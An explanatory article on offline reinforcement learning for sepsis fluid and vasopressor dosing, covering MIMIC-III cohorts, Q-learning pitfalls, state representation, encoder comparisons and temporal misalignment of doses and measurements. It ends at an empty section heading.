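# Offline evaluation of learned sepsis treatment policies in intensive care

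## What is a learned sepsis treatment policy, and why must it be judged from old records?

A learned sepsis treatment policy is a rule that a computer program derives from the records of past intensive-care patients. Given a patient's measurements, it returns a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next few hours. Researchers have built such policies since 2016 using reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions whose results may appear only at the end. Letting an untested policy set doses would be irresponsible because it could kill patients, so researchers use records of care chosen by doctors to estimate how patients would have fared under the policy. This is called off-policy evaluation.

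### The illness and the two treatments

*The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016), the source of the definition now in use, defines sepsis as life-threatening organ failure caused by a faulty response of the body to infection. In practice, doctors look for a suspected infection and a rise of at least 2 points in the SOFA score, which grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds the grades, for a worst possible total of 24.

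Septic shock is the more dangerous form of sepsis. Studies of intensive-care patients such as *The association between four scoring systems and 30-day mortality* identify it in patients who, even after enough fluid, need vasopressors to keep mean arterial pressure at 65 mm Hg or above and have more than 2 mmol of lactate per litre of blood. Lactate rises when tissues get too little oxygen. The Hospitalist puts in-hospital mortality under these definitions above 10% for sepsis and above 40% for septic shock. *World Sepsis Day 2026*, from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM), associates sepsis with one in five deaths worldwide.

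Antibiotics treat the infection, while fluids and vasopressors keep blood reaching the organs. Sepsis widens the blood vessels and makes them leak. Fluids replace the lost volume, and vasopressors narrow the vessels again. But excess fluid collects in the lungs and other tissues, and vasopressors can leave the fingers or gut without enough blood. Too little or too much of either treatment can therefore harm the patient, and doctors disagree about the right dose.

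The main international advice is the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026). Its panel suggests at least 30 mL of salt solution per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours of septic shock, about 2.1 litres for someone of 70 kg, and rates the certainty of the evidence as low. If the circulation is still poor after that, the panel suggests either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, depending on the patient and the hospital, also on low-certainty evidence. The panel is firmer about vasopressors, recommending norepinephrine as the first drug and an initial pressure target of 65 mm Hg. When the norepinephrine dose keeps climbing, it suggests adding vasopressin but does not name the dose at which to do so. Azevedo, Myatra and Hammond observe in *Using the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines in Practice* (2026) that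 randomised trials support only a minority of the recommendations.

Trials have not settled how best to balance fluids and vasopressors in septic shock. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026), in *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock*, randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients either to early vasopressors with restricted fluid or to more fluid with vasopressors later. The early-vasopressor group received about 1.1 litres less fluid in the first day. The main outcome was the same in both groups, a median of 76 out of 90 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid on the lungs was less common with early vasopressors (0.6% against 5.0%). NephJC's *ARISE FLUIDS* (2026) compares the trial with two earlier ones, CLOVERS and CLASSIC, which also did not reduce mortality.

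Similar patients therefore get different treatment, sometimes within one hospital. de Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, studied 155 patients in an intensive-care unit whose protocol called for vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Doctors did not follow the protocol in 37% of cases. Of these patients, 53% died in hospital, compared with 31% of those whose doctors followed it. An association between not following the protocol and death remained after adjustment for SOFA score and several other factors.

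This does not prove that the protocol saves lives, and de Nadal draws no causal conclusion. Doctors may depart from a protocol because a patient is doing badly in some way that the adjustment misses. Anything that influences both the treatment and the outcome is a confounder. A randomised trial removes confounders by assigning treatment at random. On the related question of timing, a trial that Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reported in November found that earlier vasopressin improved neither mortality nor other outcomes. The two studies addressed different questions, so their results do not contradict each other. The only evidence for a learned policy is observational, like de Nadal's.

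### The records

Most of this research uses one database, MIMIC-III, which Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) introduced in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*. MIT describes it as de-identified data on more than forty thousand patients who stayed in the critical care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. It includes vital signs recorded about once an hour, laboratory results, medications, and deaths in hospital and after discharge.

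The Sepsis-3 definition came out four years after these records end, so researchers have to apply it retrospectively. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) inferred suspected infection from an antibiotic prescription and a laboratory culture close together in time. They also required a SOFA score of at least 2, assuming a starting score of zero for everyone. They excluded patients who had received no intravenous fluid or had too many missing measurements, which left 17,898 people, of whom 2,315 (13%) died. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) studied 19,275 patients, also from MIMIC-III, and reported 21% mortality within 90 days. Because studies of sepsis in MIMIC-III can differ in both cohort and outcome, researchers who claim a reduction in mortality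 need to state which they used.

### One patient, three decisions

Reinforcement learning needs the patient's record in a particular form. In an invented example, doctors set the doses for a 70 kg woman with pneumonia every four hours. Her stay is much shorter than the real stays in Gottesman and colleagues' data, which averaged 13 of these intervals.

| Time | State: arterial pressure, lactate, SOFA | Action for the next 4 hours | Reward |
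|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | 58 mm Hg, 4.1 mmol/L, 9 | 1 litre of fluid, no vasopressor | 0 |
| Hour 4 | 61 mm Hg, 3.4 mmol/L, 9 | 250 mL of fluid, low-dose norepinephrine | 0 |
| Hour 8 | 68 mm Hg, 2.1 mmol/L, 7 | no fluid, low-dose norepinephrine | +100 (she survives) |

Each row has a state (the numbers that describe the patient), an action (the doses) and a reward. The sequence of rows is her trajectory. Real studies include 40 or more measurements in the state and group the doses into 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels.

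A Markov decision process links the rows. It assumes that the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and action. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) compares those chances to a prognosis. The assumption is strong because, unless the state includes the fluid given so far, the model gives our patient at hour 4 the same chances after each action as anyone else with a pressure of 61, a lactate of 3.4 and a SOFA score of 9, even someone who has already had four litres of fluid.

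A policy specifies an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. Liu and colleagues liken it to a clinical protocol, though it can be far more detailed than any written protocol. The doctors who treated this woman were also following a policy, even if nobody wrote it down. Researchers call this the behaviour policy and have to estimate it from what the doctors did.

The return is the sum of a trajectory's rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, her return counted from hour 0 is 0 + 0 + 0.95² × 100, or about 90. If she had died, the final reward would have been −100 and her return about −90. The value of a policy is the average return if doctors followed it. If 80 of 100 patients like her survived under some policy, its value for them would be 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 90 = 54. Gottesman and colleagues make the same calculation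 for their whole cohort. With 13 steps, a discount factor of 0.95 and 21% mortality, the value of the physicians' policy is about 30.

Suppose a learned policy would have started norepinephrine at hour 0. The table doesn't show what her pressure would have been at hour 4, or whether she would have lived, because it records only the treatment she got and what followed. If doctors followed the new policy on many patients, researchers could average those patients' returns to get an on-policy estimate. Otherwise, they need records of other patients who were in her condition and did get early norepinephrine, and they have to assume that those patients did not differ from her in some way the state leaves out.

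### How a program gets a policy out of records

The usual method is Q-learning. It estimates a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a: the return to expect from giving dose a in state s and then choosing the best available dose at every later step. The estimates have to satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ],

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor and s′ the next state, and the maximum runs over all the actions a′ possible there. The program works backwards from outcomes. Say 100 patients in the records were in the hour-8 state and got the doses our patient got, and 90 lived. Q for those doses is then 90 − 10 = 80. If no other dose in that state scores higher, a dose at hour 4 that always led there would earn 0.95 × 80 = 76. In reality patients move on to many different states, and the program averages over them. It repeats the calculation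 until the numbers settle, and the learned policy is then to give, in each state, the dose with the highest Q.

Researchers call this method offline reinforcement learning because it uses a fixed set of records and no new patients. It can combine one doctor's good second decision with another's good third decision. In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) say they chose it partly because it can infer a good strategy from examples that are not themselves good.

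The maximum in the Bellman equation is taken over all 25 dose combinations, including those that no doctor ever gave in that state. The records contain no outcomes from which to estimate Q for those doses. In a table, Q keeps its initial value, and a neural network extrapolates from other patients. Some of these estimates will be too high, the maximum selects the high ones, and the Bellman equation carries the errors back to earlier states. A program learning a board game would correct such an error by playing the overrated move and losing, but a program learning from old records cannot try the dose to see what happens.

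Batch-constrained Q-learning, a later method, limits the doses that Q-learning can choose from. It first fits a model of what clinicians did in each state, then allows only doses whose estimated probability is at least a set fraction of the most common dose's. With a fraction of 0.3, if the most common dose has a probability of 40%, another dose needs at least 12% to be allowed. A fraction of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and a fraction of 1 copies the most common treatment. The method cannot discover a good treatment that doctors hardly ever gave, but this limit seems acceptable because nobody could check such a discovery from the same records anyway. Gottesman and colleagues advise the same restraint.

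Sepsis dosing has been a test case for these methods almost from the start. In 2016 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues sorted patients into a limited number of states, computed a best dose for each, and compared the Q-values of their policy with those of the physicians. Raghu and colleagues built a continuous-state model, which fed the measurements themselves to a neural network, and warned that comparing Q-values directly can give wrong estimates of performance. In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published the best-known system, the AI Clinician, and claimed that its choices had a higher average value than the clinicians' own.

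### What went wrong for the sickest patients

When Gottesman and colleagues ran a standard algorithm on their MIMIC-III cohort, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. The algorithm was working as designed, but no intensive-care doctor would accept this recommendation.

Patients with very high SOFA scores are so ill that nearly all receive aggressive treatment and many still die. Suppose 60 of every 100 die. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the average final reward for aggressive treatment is 40 − 60 = −20. The records contain almost no untreated patients this sick, so there is nothing to lower the estimated reward for no treatment. If that estimate started at 0, it stays there, and the learned policy favors no treatment because 0 is higher than −20. A neural network can also come to favor no treatment because patients who got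 little treatment were mostly less sick and mostly lived, and the network may predict similarly good outcomes for very sick patients if they go untreated, a case missing from its data.

Raghu and colleagues had a similar problem in their paper on deep reinforcement learning. For patients with SOFA scores above 15, their policy's doses differed from the physicians', which they attributed to the very small number of data points. Mortality in this group was not lowest where the two sets of doses matched, and they suggested that doctors might do better not to rely on the model for such patients. Their cohort rules probably made the problem worse, because excluding everyone who received no intravenous fluid removed the only complete trajectories that could show how patients fare without it.

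The algorithm estimates that withholding treatment raises the value from −20 to 0, so a researcher who judged the policy by its Q-values would report a gain. A useful estimate must come from outcomes that patients actually had, and it must account for how few of those patients received what the policy recommends.

Replacing the records with trials would be difficult. The trial of early vasopressors took 51 hospitals to compare two broad strategies, while a learned policy chooses among 25 dose combinations every four hours. Gottesman and colleagues argue that dismissing the records would be like telling a clinician never to learn from colleagues. But some mistakes in a learned policy are harder to catch than minimal treatment for the dying. A policy that gave slightly too little norepinephrine at a SOFA score of 9 would look reasonable to a doctor because the guidelines leave that choice open.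 Only a sound estimate of the policy's value could expose the mistake.

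## How is a patient's record turned into a state?

In the invented example, three numbers described the woman with pneumonia in each four-hour window. In a real chart, laboratory results arrive a few times a day, some tests are ordered once or never, and now and then somebody mistypes a value. Researchers have to turn the chart into one list of numbers per window before any learning can start. A policy cannot respond to anything they leave out, and anyone who later estimates its value from the same lists will lack the same information.

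### From the chart to 47 numbers

The usual method is the one Raghu and colleagues used in their 2017 work on continuous states. They extracted demographics, vital signs, laboratory results and fluid totals, and divided each stay into four-hour windows, a length that affects what a program learns. When a window held several readings of one kind, they took the mean or the sum. Our patient's hourly pressures of 56, 57, 59 and 60 average to 58, and urine outputs of 40, 30, 20 and 30 mL add up to 120 mL.

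Raghu and colleagues then dropped variables with too many missing values and filled the remaining gaps using nearest neighbours. If our patient has no albumin result, the program fills it in from the windows most similar to hers on the other variables. They then capped values beyond clinical limits. If the steps ran in the order listed, values were averaged before they were capped, so capping only partly corrects typing errors. For example, a heart rate entered as 820 among readings of 82, 84 and 86 gives a mean of 268, and a cap of, say, 250 still leaves the value far too high.

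The last step is normalising, which means subtracting the cohort's mean from each measurement and dividing by the cohort's standard deviation. If the mean pressure were 78 with a standard deviation of 16, her 58 would become −1.25. Without this step, whenever a program compared two patients, differences in platelet count, which is in the hundreds, would far outweigh differences in pH, which changes by tenths. The result is 47 numbers for each patient in each window.

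Other groups prepare the data differently, mostly in how they fill gaps. Killian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, carried the last value forward for a clinically sensible time, then used nearest neighbours. Kumar, Saran and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment*, carried the last value forward and used the median where there was none. Small differences in preparation can also change which patients are included. Killian and colleagues had 19,418 patients, of whom about 9% died within 48 hours of their final observation. Khakharova, Sakizloglou and Lambers (2025), in *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, reused Killian and colleagues' preparation code and got 18,573 patients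 with a mortality of about 6%.

All these ways of filling gaps insert a plausible number and erase the fact that nobody took a measurement. That fact can matter because a worried doctor orders another lactate, while one who isn't worried may wait until morning. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) describes a state that keeps this information, because a decoder has to reconstruct both the measurements and the pattern of missing values from it. On MIMIC-III, about 89% of the time, a model using this state ranked a patient who died after the first 72 hours above one who lived. The policy gains were clearest among the sickest patients. The 89% figure measures how well the model predicts death, though, and a state that is good for that may not be good for choosing doses.

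### What the numbers leave hidden

Even a complete and accurate chart gives only indirect evidence of a patient's condition. Clinicians don't directly measure how leaky the blood vessels are, and blood pressure and lactate reflect it late and imperfectly. This is called partial observability. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) describes the standard model for a related problem, in which a hidden true state produces an observation at each step and only the observation is recorded. The Markov assumption holds for the hidden states but not for the observations, because yesterday's measurements can help predict tomorrow's even when today's are known.

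The remedy in theory is to use the whole history of observations and doses up to the present. But a history grows with every window and no two are alike, so a program could never find enough matching patients. Researchers therefore look for a short summary, s, for which

P(next observation | s, dose) ≈ P(next observation | full history, dose).

If the two sides were equal, the Markov assumption would cost nothing, at least for predicting what the chart will show next.

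Besides supporting prediction, a state has to meet two other requirements, which Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) list in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* It has to contain the confounders, or the estimated effect of a dose will be biased. It should also contain whatever makes a treatment work better in one patient than in another, because a good policy bases doses on those factors. Summarizing the record can easily discard a recorded confounder, and it cannot recover one that was never recorded.

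### Four kinds of state

| State | What it consists of | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | the number of a group of similar windows | a count of real patients behind each estimate | differences within the group; the past |
| Raw vector | the 47 scaled measurements | every current measurement | the past; any exact repeat of a state |
| Autoencoder vector | a shorter list from which a network can rebuild the 47 | the main patterns among current measurements | rare details; clinical meaning; the past |
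| Recurrent summary | a list that a network revises at each window | whatever in past measurements and doses helped in training | the rest of the past; clinical meaning |

Clustering is the oldest of the four in this field. The usual algorithm, k-means, places a chosen number of centres among the windows, assigns each window to its nearest centre, moves every centre to the average of its members, and repeats until little changes. The state is then the cluster's number. This makes the arithmetic of the previous section possible, because the program can count how many patients in cluster 37 got each dose and how they fared. Gottesman and colleagues' cohort comes to roughly 250,000 windows. With 100 clusters, each would have about 2,500 windows on average, or 100 for each of the 25 dose combinations if doctors used them all equally often, which they don't. With 750 clusters, the number they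 used when estimating policy values, there would be about 13 windows for each combination.

K-means starts from randomly placed centres, and different starts give different clusters. To test how much this matters, Gottesman and colleagues divided the current measurements into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times, changing nothing but the random start. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments, give or take 5 points. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%, give or take 2. Two policies that picked among 25 treatment combinations at random would agree 4% of the time.

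Some of that disagreement may be mild, since choosing the neighbouring dose level presumably counted as a mismatch. Even so, a patient's recommended dose would usually have changed with a random number that has nothing to do with medicine. This is probably because a policy picks the dose with the best estimate in each cluster. When several doses have similar estimates, moving a few patients from one cluster to another is enough to change which dose it picks.

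The AI Clinician, described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018), uses the same kind of state. Komorowski and colleagues prepared 48 variables per window, clustered the training data in 500 different ways and built a model from each. They kept the model whose policy had the highest lower confidence limit on its estimated value in held-out patients. If their clusterings varied as much as Gottesman and colleagues' did, the 500 candidates included many quite different treatment plans, and the choice among them depended entirely on the value estimate.

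Using the raw vector as the state avoids cluster boundaries. In Raghu and colleagues' continuous-state network, pressures of 64 and 66 lead to similar estimates, whereas clustering could put them in different groups. But hardly any two windows are identical, so outcomes can no longer be counted state by state, and each estimate depends on how the network generalises from similar patients.

Raghu and colleagues also tried an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the first compresses the measurements into a new vector and the second tries to rebuild them from it. Theirs had one hidden layer and a penalty that pushed most of its values towards zero, which was meant to give the learning algorithm a simpler input. The policy learned from this vector had the lowest estimated mortality of those they compared. But an autoencoder is trained to rebuild its inputs, and once these are normalised,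 an error in magnesium counts as much as an equal error in lactate, regardless of which matters more for dosing.

None of these three states contains the past, unless a variable such as total urine output happens to carry some of it.

### Joining past windows to the present one

The simplest way to include a patient's past in the state is history stacking, which combines the measurements from the last few time windows with the current ones. For example, two hypothetical patients who both now have a blood pressure of 65 and a lactate of 2.5 would have different states if their measurements in those earlier windows differed.

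| | 12 hours ago | 8 hours ago | 4 hours ago | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A: pressure, lactate | 54, 5.0 | 58, 4.1 | 62, 3.2 | 65, 2.5 |
| Patient B: pressure, lactate | 82, 1.1 | 77, 1.4 | 71, 1.9 | 65, 2.5 |

Patients A and B have the same current measurements, but A is recovering and B is getting worse. If these trends continue, A's lactate in four hours might be 2.0 and B's 3.2. A model given only the current measurements must make the same prediction for both. If the two kinds of patient are equally common, that prediction is 2.6, which is wrong for both. The Markov assumption fails here because knowing the earlier lactates would change the prediction.

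The damage to estimated treatment effects can be worse. Suppose doctors give no vasopressors to 100 patients like A, and 90 live. They give vasopressors to 100 patients like B, and 60 live, ten more than would have lived without the drug. In a state that merges the two groups, survival is 90% without the drug and 60% with it, so a program would learn to withhold it. The trend is a confounder because the doctors could see it and acted on it, but the state leaves it out even though it was in the chart.

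With stacking, the two patients have different states, so the program can learn separately from patients like A and patients like B. The Markov assumption also becomes more plausible. When the state covers four windows, each step forward drops the oldest window and adds one new set of measurements. Under the assumption, those new measurements can depend on the last 16 hours and the current dose, rather than on only the last four hours and the current dose.

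In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and Singh (2018) joined the previous three windows to the current one to form a vector of length 198. They list 48 features, which makes 192 numbers over four windows. They do not itemise the other six, but the fluid and vasopressor doses from the three earlier windows would account for them.

Raghu and colleagues chose three past windows by cross-validation. A researcher splits the data into parts, fits a model on all but one, measures its error on the part left out, and repeats until each part has been left out once. The researcher then picks the number of past windows that predicts best on unseen patients. Raghu and colleagues give no errors for the other lengths, so it's hard to know how much better three windows predicted. They also compared lengths by how accurately the model predicted measurements, and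 a longer history could still matter for choosing doses even if it barely improves the next prediction.

Stacking omits anything older than the earliest stacked window, such as the four litres of fluid a patient may have had the day before. It also cannot recover the swings within each window, which averaging has already erased. Stacking includes filled gaps along with real measurements. If doctors measured lactate once and the program carried the value forward, the stack contains 4.1, 4.1, 4.1, 4.1, and the patient looks stable although nobody retested them. A newly admitted patient has no earlier windows to stack. Stacking also makes the vector four times as long without adding patients, so each pattern in it has fewer examples.

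A state that omits past doses loses important information. Gottesman and colleagues say the clinical problem determines whether predicting the response to a vasopressor requires the last dose, the total so far or every dose. Lu and colleagues tested the effect of omitting past doses altogether, using data from 7,956 MIMIC-III patients in one-hour windows. They trained the same algorithm with and without the total fluid and vasopressor given so far. Without the totals, the policy recommended some vasopressor at every time point, and its recommended dosing was 1.6 to 1.8 times as high for vasopressors and 1.7 to 3.1 times as high for fluids.

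Lu and colleagues convincingly explain why leaving past doses out of the state makes treatment look better than it is. Patients who have already had a great deal of treatment gain less from more of it, are more likely to do badly, and are more likely to have a doctor who holds back. Without past doses in the state, they look like ordinary patients who went untreated and did badly. The two earlier sepsis studies in their comparison both left out treatment history. One of them used a recurrent network over the full history of measurements, so including a long history does not solve the problem unless that history contains the doses.

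### Predicting the next window

A stacked state can also be the input to a patient model, which predicts how a patient's measurements will change after a given dose. Raghu, Komorowski and Singh wanted such a model so that a program could practise on simulated patients. They compared four kinds by their mean squared error on held-out data. Each model took the measurements and doses from the current window and the previous three, and predicted the change in every measurement by the next window.

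Linear regression, which adds up weighted inputs, had an error of 0.195. A feedforward neural network, which passes the inputs through two layers and has no memory, reached 0.171. A recurrent network, which carries a running summary from window to window, reached 0.122. A Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of likely values instead of a single one, had the highest error, 0.220. If the measurements were scaled to unit variance, as in the same group's earlier work, the feedforward network's predictions were typically off by about 0.4 of a standard deviation.

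They chose the feedforward network anyway, because the recurrent network predicted the first windows of a stay poorly. Its low average error came from very accurate predictions late in the stay. A simulation starts from one state and feeds each prediction into the next, for ten windows in their case, so errors in the first step carry into the later ones. The early windows also matter because most of the resuscitation happens then.

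Starting from a patient's first state and applying the doses the doctors gave, the chosen network followed the general course of the SOFA score for some patients but not others, and its predictions got worse further ahead. Raghu and colleagues found the model less accurate for patients with low or high SOFA scores, so they also tested combined policies that used the clinicians' dosing pattern for those patients and the learned policy only for patients with scores in between.

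### Does a better summary give a better policy?

A recurrent network can in principle replace stacking. At each window it computes a new summary from the old summary, the latest measurements and the latest dose, so it isn't limited to the last three windows. What the summary retains depends on the training task. For the approximate information state, the task is to predict the next observation from the summary and the next dose, which turns the condition on s in the formula above into a training objective. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained such a network on 38 features and added a second output to reconstruct the current observation.

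Killian and colleagues ran the most useful comparison of these encoders. They trained seven of them to predict the next window's 33 measurements. Six were recurrent, and the seventh was an autoencoder limited to the current window and one dose. They then used the same batch-constrained algorithm to learn a policy from each encoder, and scored the policies by weighted importance sampling, which averages the logged returns and gives more weight to patients whose doctors dosed as the policy would.

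| Encoder | Error in predicting the next window | Estimated value of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled dynamics module | 0.465 | below the autoencoder's |
| Plain recurrent network | 0.466 | above the autoencoder's |
| Approximate information state | 0.468 | above the autoencoder's |
| ODE-RNN | 0.470 | below the autoencoder's |
| Autoencoder, no history | 0.480 | – |
| Neural controlled differential equation | 0.489 | highest by a wide margin |
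| Deep signature transform | 0.586 | below the autoencoder's |

History improved the predictions by about 3% at best, less than the example of patients A and B might suggest. Either most patients' next four hours look much like their last four, or gap-filling had already flattened many of the trends. Prediction error also had little relation to how the policies ranked. The encoder with the lowest error gave a worse policy than the autoencoder, while the best policy came from the second-worst predictor, a network whose summary changes continuously along a smooth curve drawn through the measurements. Choosing a state by its prediction error, as the cross-validation for stacking did, may therefore pick the wrong one. Or the policy estimates may be too noisy to rank the policies, and Killian and colleagues' results do not show which explanation is right.

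They also found that summaries longer than about 64 numbers predicted no better than shorter ones, and often worse, and that adding age, sex and other background facts generally helped. Forcing the summary to correlate with severity scores such as SOFA separated survivors from non-survivors more clearly for most encoders, but it slightly worsened prediction and did not improve the policies.

Gao (2025), in *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, disputes that last result, arguing that Killian and colleagues trained the continuous network for a fixed time and missed that it becomes numerically unstable. Gao froze one network twice, once while it was stable and once after it had trained too long, and learned a policy from each version with identical settings. With +1 for survival and −1 for death, the estimated value was 0.92 for the first and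 practically zero for the second. Gao reads the second value as a failure of the estimate, which seems right. Taken literally, it would mean that about half the patients die. With stable training, tying the summary to severity scores did help.

The estimated value of 0.92 may be too high. About 9.2% of Gao's patients died, so the doctors' average return before discounting was about 0.82, and 0.92 would mean cutting deaths to 4%. Gao also chose the settings by their estimated value and reported the value on validation patients, which favours settings that scored well by chance. The contrast between the two checkpoints is more reliable evidence that the choice of when to stop training an encoder, made before any dose is considered, can completely change the estimate.

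Even similar encoders can lead to different treatment recommendations. Lu and colleagues replaced one recurrent design, the LSTM, with a similar one, the GRU, and kept everything else the same. The GRU version recommended fluid far more often than either the LSTM version or the doctors. When they also removed past doses from the state, the GRU version recommended the maximum of both treatments most of the time. They found no clinical or statistical reason to prefer either design.

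Newer work has mostly added structure. Khakharova and colleagues turn each stay into a graph in which every window is a node and the doses are attributes of the links between windows. They chose this design because of Lu and colleagues' warning, so that treatment history is always present. They compare two graph networks with Killian and colleagues' autoencoder and see potential in the approach, but stress that learning a good representation is still difficult. Kumar and colleagues instead use a 30-number snapshot, which includes indicators of earlier fluid or vasopressor treatment, and a network that learns which of the numbers to weight most. They use clusters only to sort newly arrived patients into risk groups.

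No statistic can certify that a state contains every confounder, so Gottesman and colleagues advise asking clinicians whether it looks sufficient for the decision. A clinician can review a list of 198 named measurements and might notice that the fluid given yesterday is missing. When the state is 64 unnamed numbers from a recurrent network, the best available substitute is an indirect check, such as Gao's test of whether the state correlates with the severity scores. The average correlation in the stable version was about 0.45.

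## How does the choice of time step change what is learned and measured?

Each state in the previous section summarised four hours of a patient's stay. The window's length also determines how often a policy can change a dose. How researchers match windows to doses determines whether a state describes the patient before or after treatment.

### Why researchers use windows, and why four hours

A Markov decision process requires time steps, which a patient's chart doesn't have, so researchers divide the record into equal intervals. Doctors instead choose when to measure and when to treat based on how the patient is doing, as Schulam and Saria (2018) point out in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*.

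*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare, 43 of which had resampled their data to fixed intervals. Of the other seven, three had data that were already regular, three treated irregular visits as if they were evenly spaced, and one modelled the intervals explicitly.

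Sepsis studies usually use four-hour time steps. Raghu and colleagues used them in 2017, and Sun and Tang trace their popularity to the AI Clinician a year later. Sun and Tang list 13 sepsis studies, ten of them with four-hour steps only. One of the ten is listed incorrectly, because Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) used one-hour steps when they tried to reproduce the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Most later groups seem to have adopted the four-hour interval without arguing for it.

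Lu and colleagues argue that shorter windows would be better with unlimited data, because the state would describe the patient closer to the moment of decision and the policy could respond sooner. With limited data, the extra flexibility can make the learned policy unstable. Doctors treating sepsis decide more often than every four hours, but Lu and colleagues consider either length defensible.

### When the state already contains the drug's effect

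Suppose a man's blood pressure falls at 09:00 and his doctor starts a vasopressor at 10:00, just after the third of these invented readings.

| Time | Mean arterial pressure (mm Hg) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 76 | |
| 09:00 | 55 | pressure falls |
| 10:00 | 54 | vasopressor starts |
| 11:00 | 79 | pressure has recovered |

Vasopressors act almost at once, so a fall in blood pressure, a treatment and a recovery can all fit inside one four-hour time step. A patient's mean arterial pressure might then average 66 mmHg from 08:00 to 12:00, just above the usual target of 65. If a researcher takes the state and the action from that same window, the data show a vasopressor given at a pressure of 66. Jeter and colleagues raised this problem in their critique of the AI Clinician. A program could learn from such rows to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure.

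Temporal misalignment is researchers' term for a state that includes readings taken after the action it is supposed to explain. For example, a doctor treating a patient at 10:00 sees a blood pressure of 54, but the policy learns from an average that includes an 11:00 reading and could not be calculated until noon.

Misalignment also distorts the estimated effect of the drug. If the drug had failed and the 11:00 reading had been 55, the average would have been 60. The program therefore puts patients who respond and patients who don't into different states before it compares any doses. Within the state of 66, it compares treated patients who recovered from a dangerous fall with untreated patients whose pressure stayed at 66 all morning. The drug will probably look worse than it is because the untreated patients were never as ill. Within the state of 60, the treated patients are those for whom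 the drug did not work.

A held-out test set does not expose the error, because researchers normally prepare it with the same code, so its states also contain the response to the drug. As in training, the learned policy chooses doses using information from after the dose, and so does the estimated behaviour policy. The estimator then credits the learned policy with choices it could not make at a bedside. To find the error, a researcher has to rebuild the test set with the times in the right order, or run the policy in a setting where each dose is chosen before the response occurs.

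Readers can't always tell whether a study has this problem. Raghu and colleagues, for instance, describe their preprocessing without specifying which window's dose goes with which state.

### Taking the action from the next window

The correction is a change of index. Sun and Tang build the state for step k from measurements up to the end of window k, and take as its action the doses given in window k + 1. They cite for this *Off by a Beat* (2025), a workshop paper by Tang, Yao and colleagues on temporal misalignment in healthcare. If the man's average pressure was 75 from 04:00 to 08:00 and 72 from 12:00 to 16:00, with the drug still running, the two conventions give these pairs:

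| State | Action from the same window | Action from the next window |
|---|---|---|
| 04:00–08:00, pressure 75 | none | vasopressor |
| 08:00–12:00, pressure 66 | vasopressor | vasopressor |

In the right-hand column, no state includes the effect of its own action. The value of 66 still reflects the dose that started at 10:00, but by noon that dose is part of the patient's history, and a doctor would know about it too.

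In the first row of that column, the vasopressor now appears to be a response to a pressure of 75, and the fall to 55 appears to come after it. Frost and colleagues measured how often this reversal happens in 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients who received continuous insulin. They found 39,342 pairs in which a high glucose reading preceded a matching change in the insulin rate, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 pairs for low glucose, with a median delay of 8 minutes. When both events in a pair fall in one window, the next-window rule treats the glucose reading as a result of the insulin change that it prompted. This happened to more than 70% of the pairs even with one-hour windows, and the share rose as the windows got wider.

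Simple arithmetic gives about the same answer. If a window boundary falls at random, two events 14 minutes apart fall in the same one-hour window 46 times in 60, or 77% of the time, and in the same four-hour window 94% of the time. The data are about insulin, but doctors presumably respond to a blood pressure of 54 at least as fast as to high glucose.

The next-window rule is still the better of the two because a policy that uses it needs only information available when it acts. But the rule makes a quick reaction look like a mistake, and no choice of index can fix that while the windows are much longer than the doctors' reaction time.

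Lu and colleagues avoided both problems by ending a one-hour window whenever a treatment began inside it and moving later measurements to the next window. Under this rule, the man's window would close at 10:00 with an average of 62, which includes the fall that prompted the drug but not the recovery. They describe this rebinning as rare in reinforcement learning. Its drawback is that the steps no longer have equal lengths.

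### What averaging does to an estimated effect

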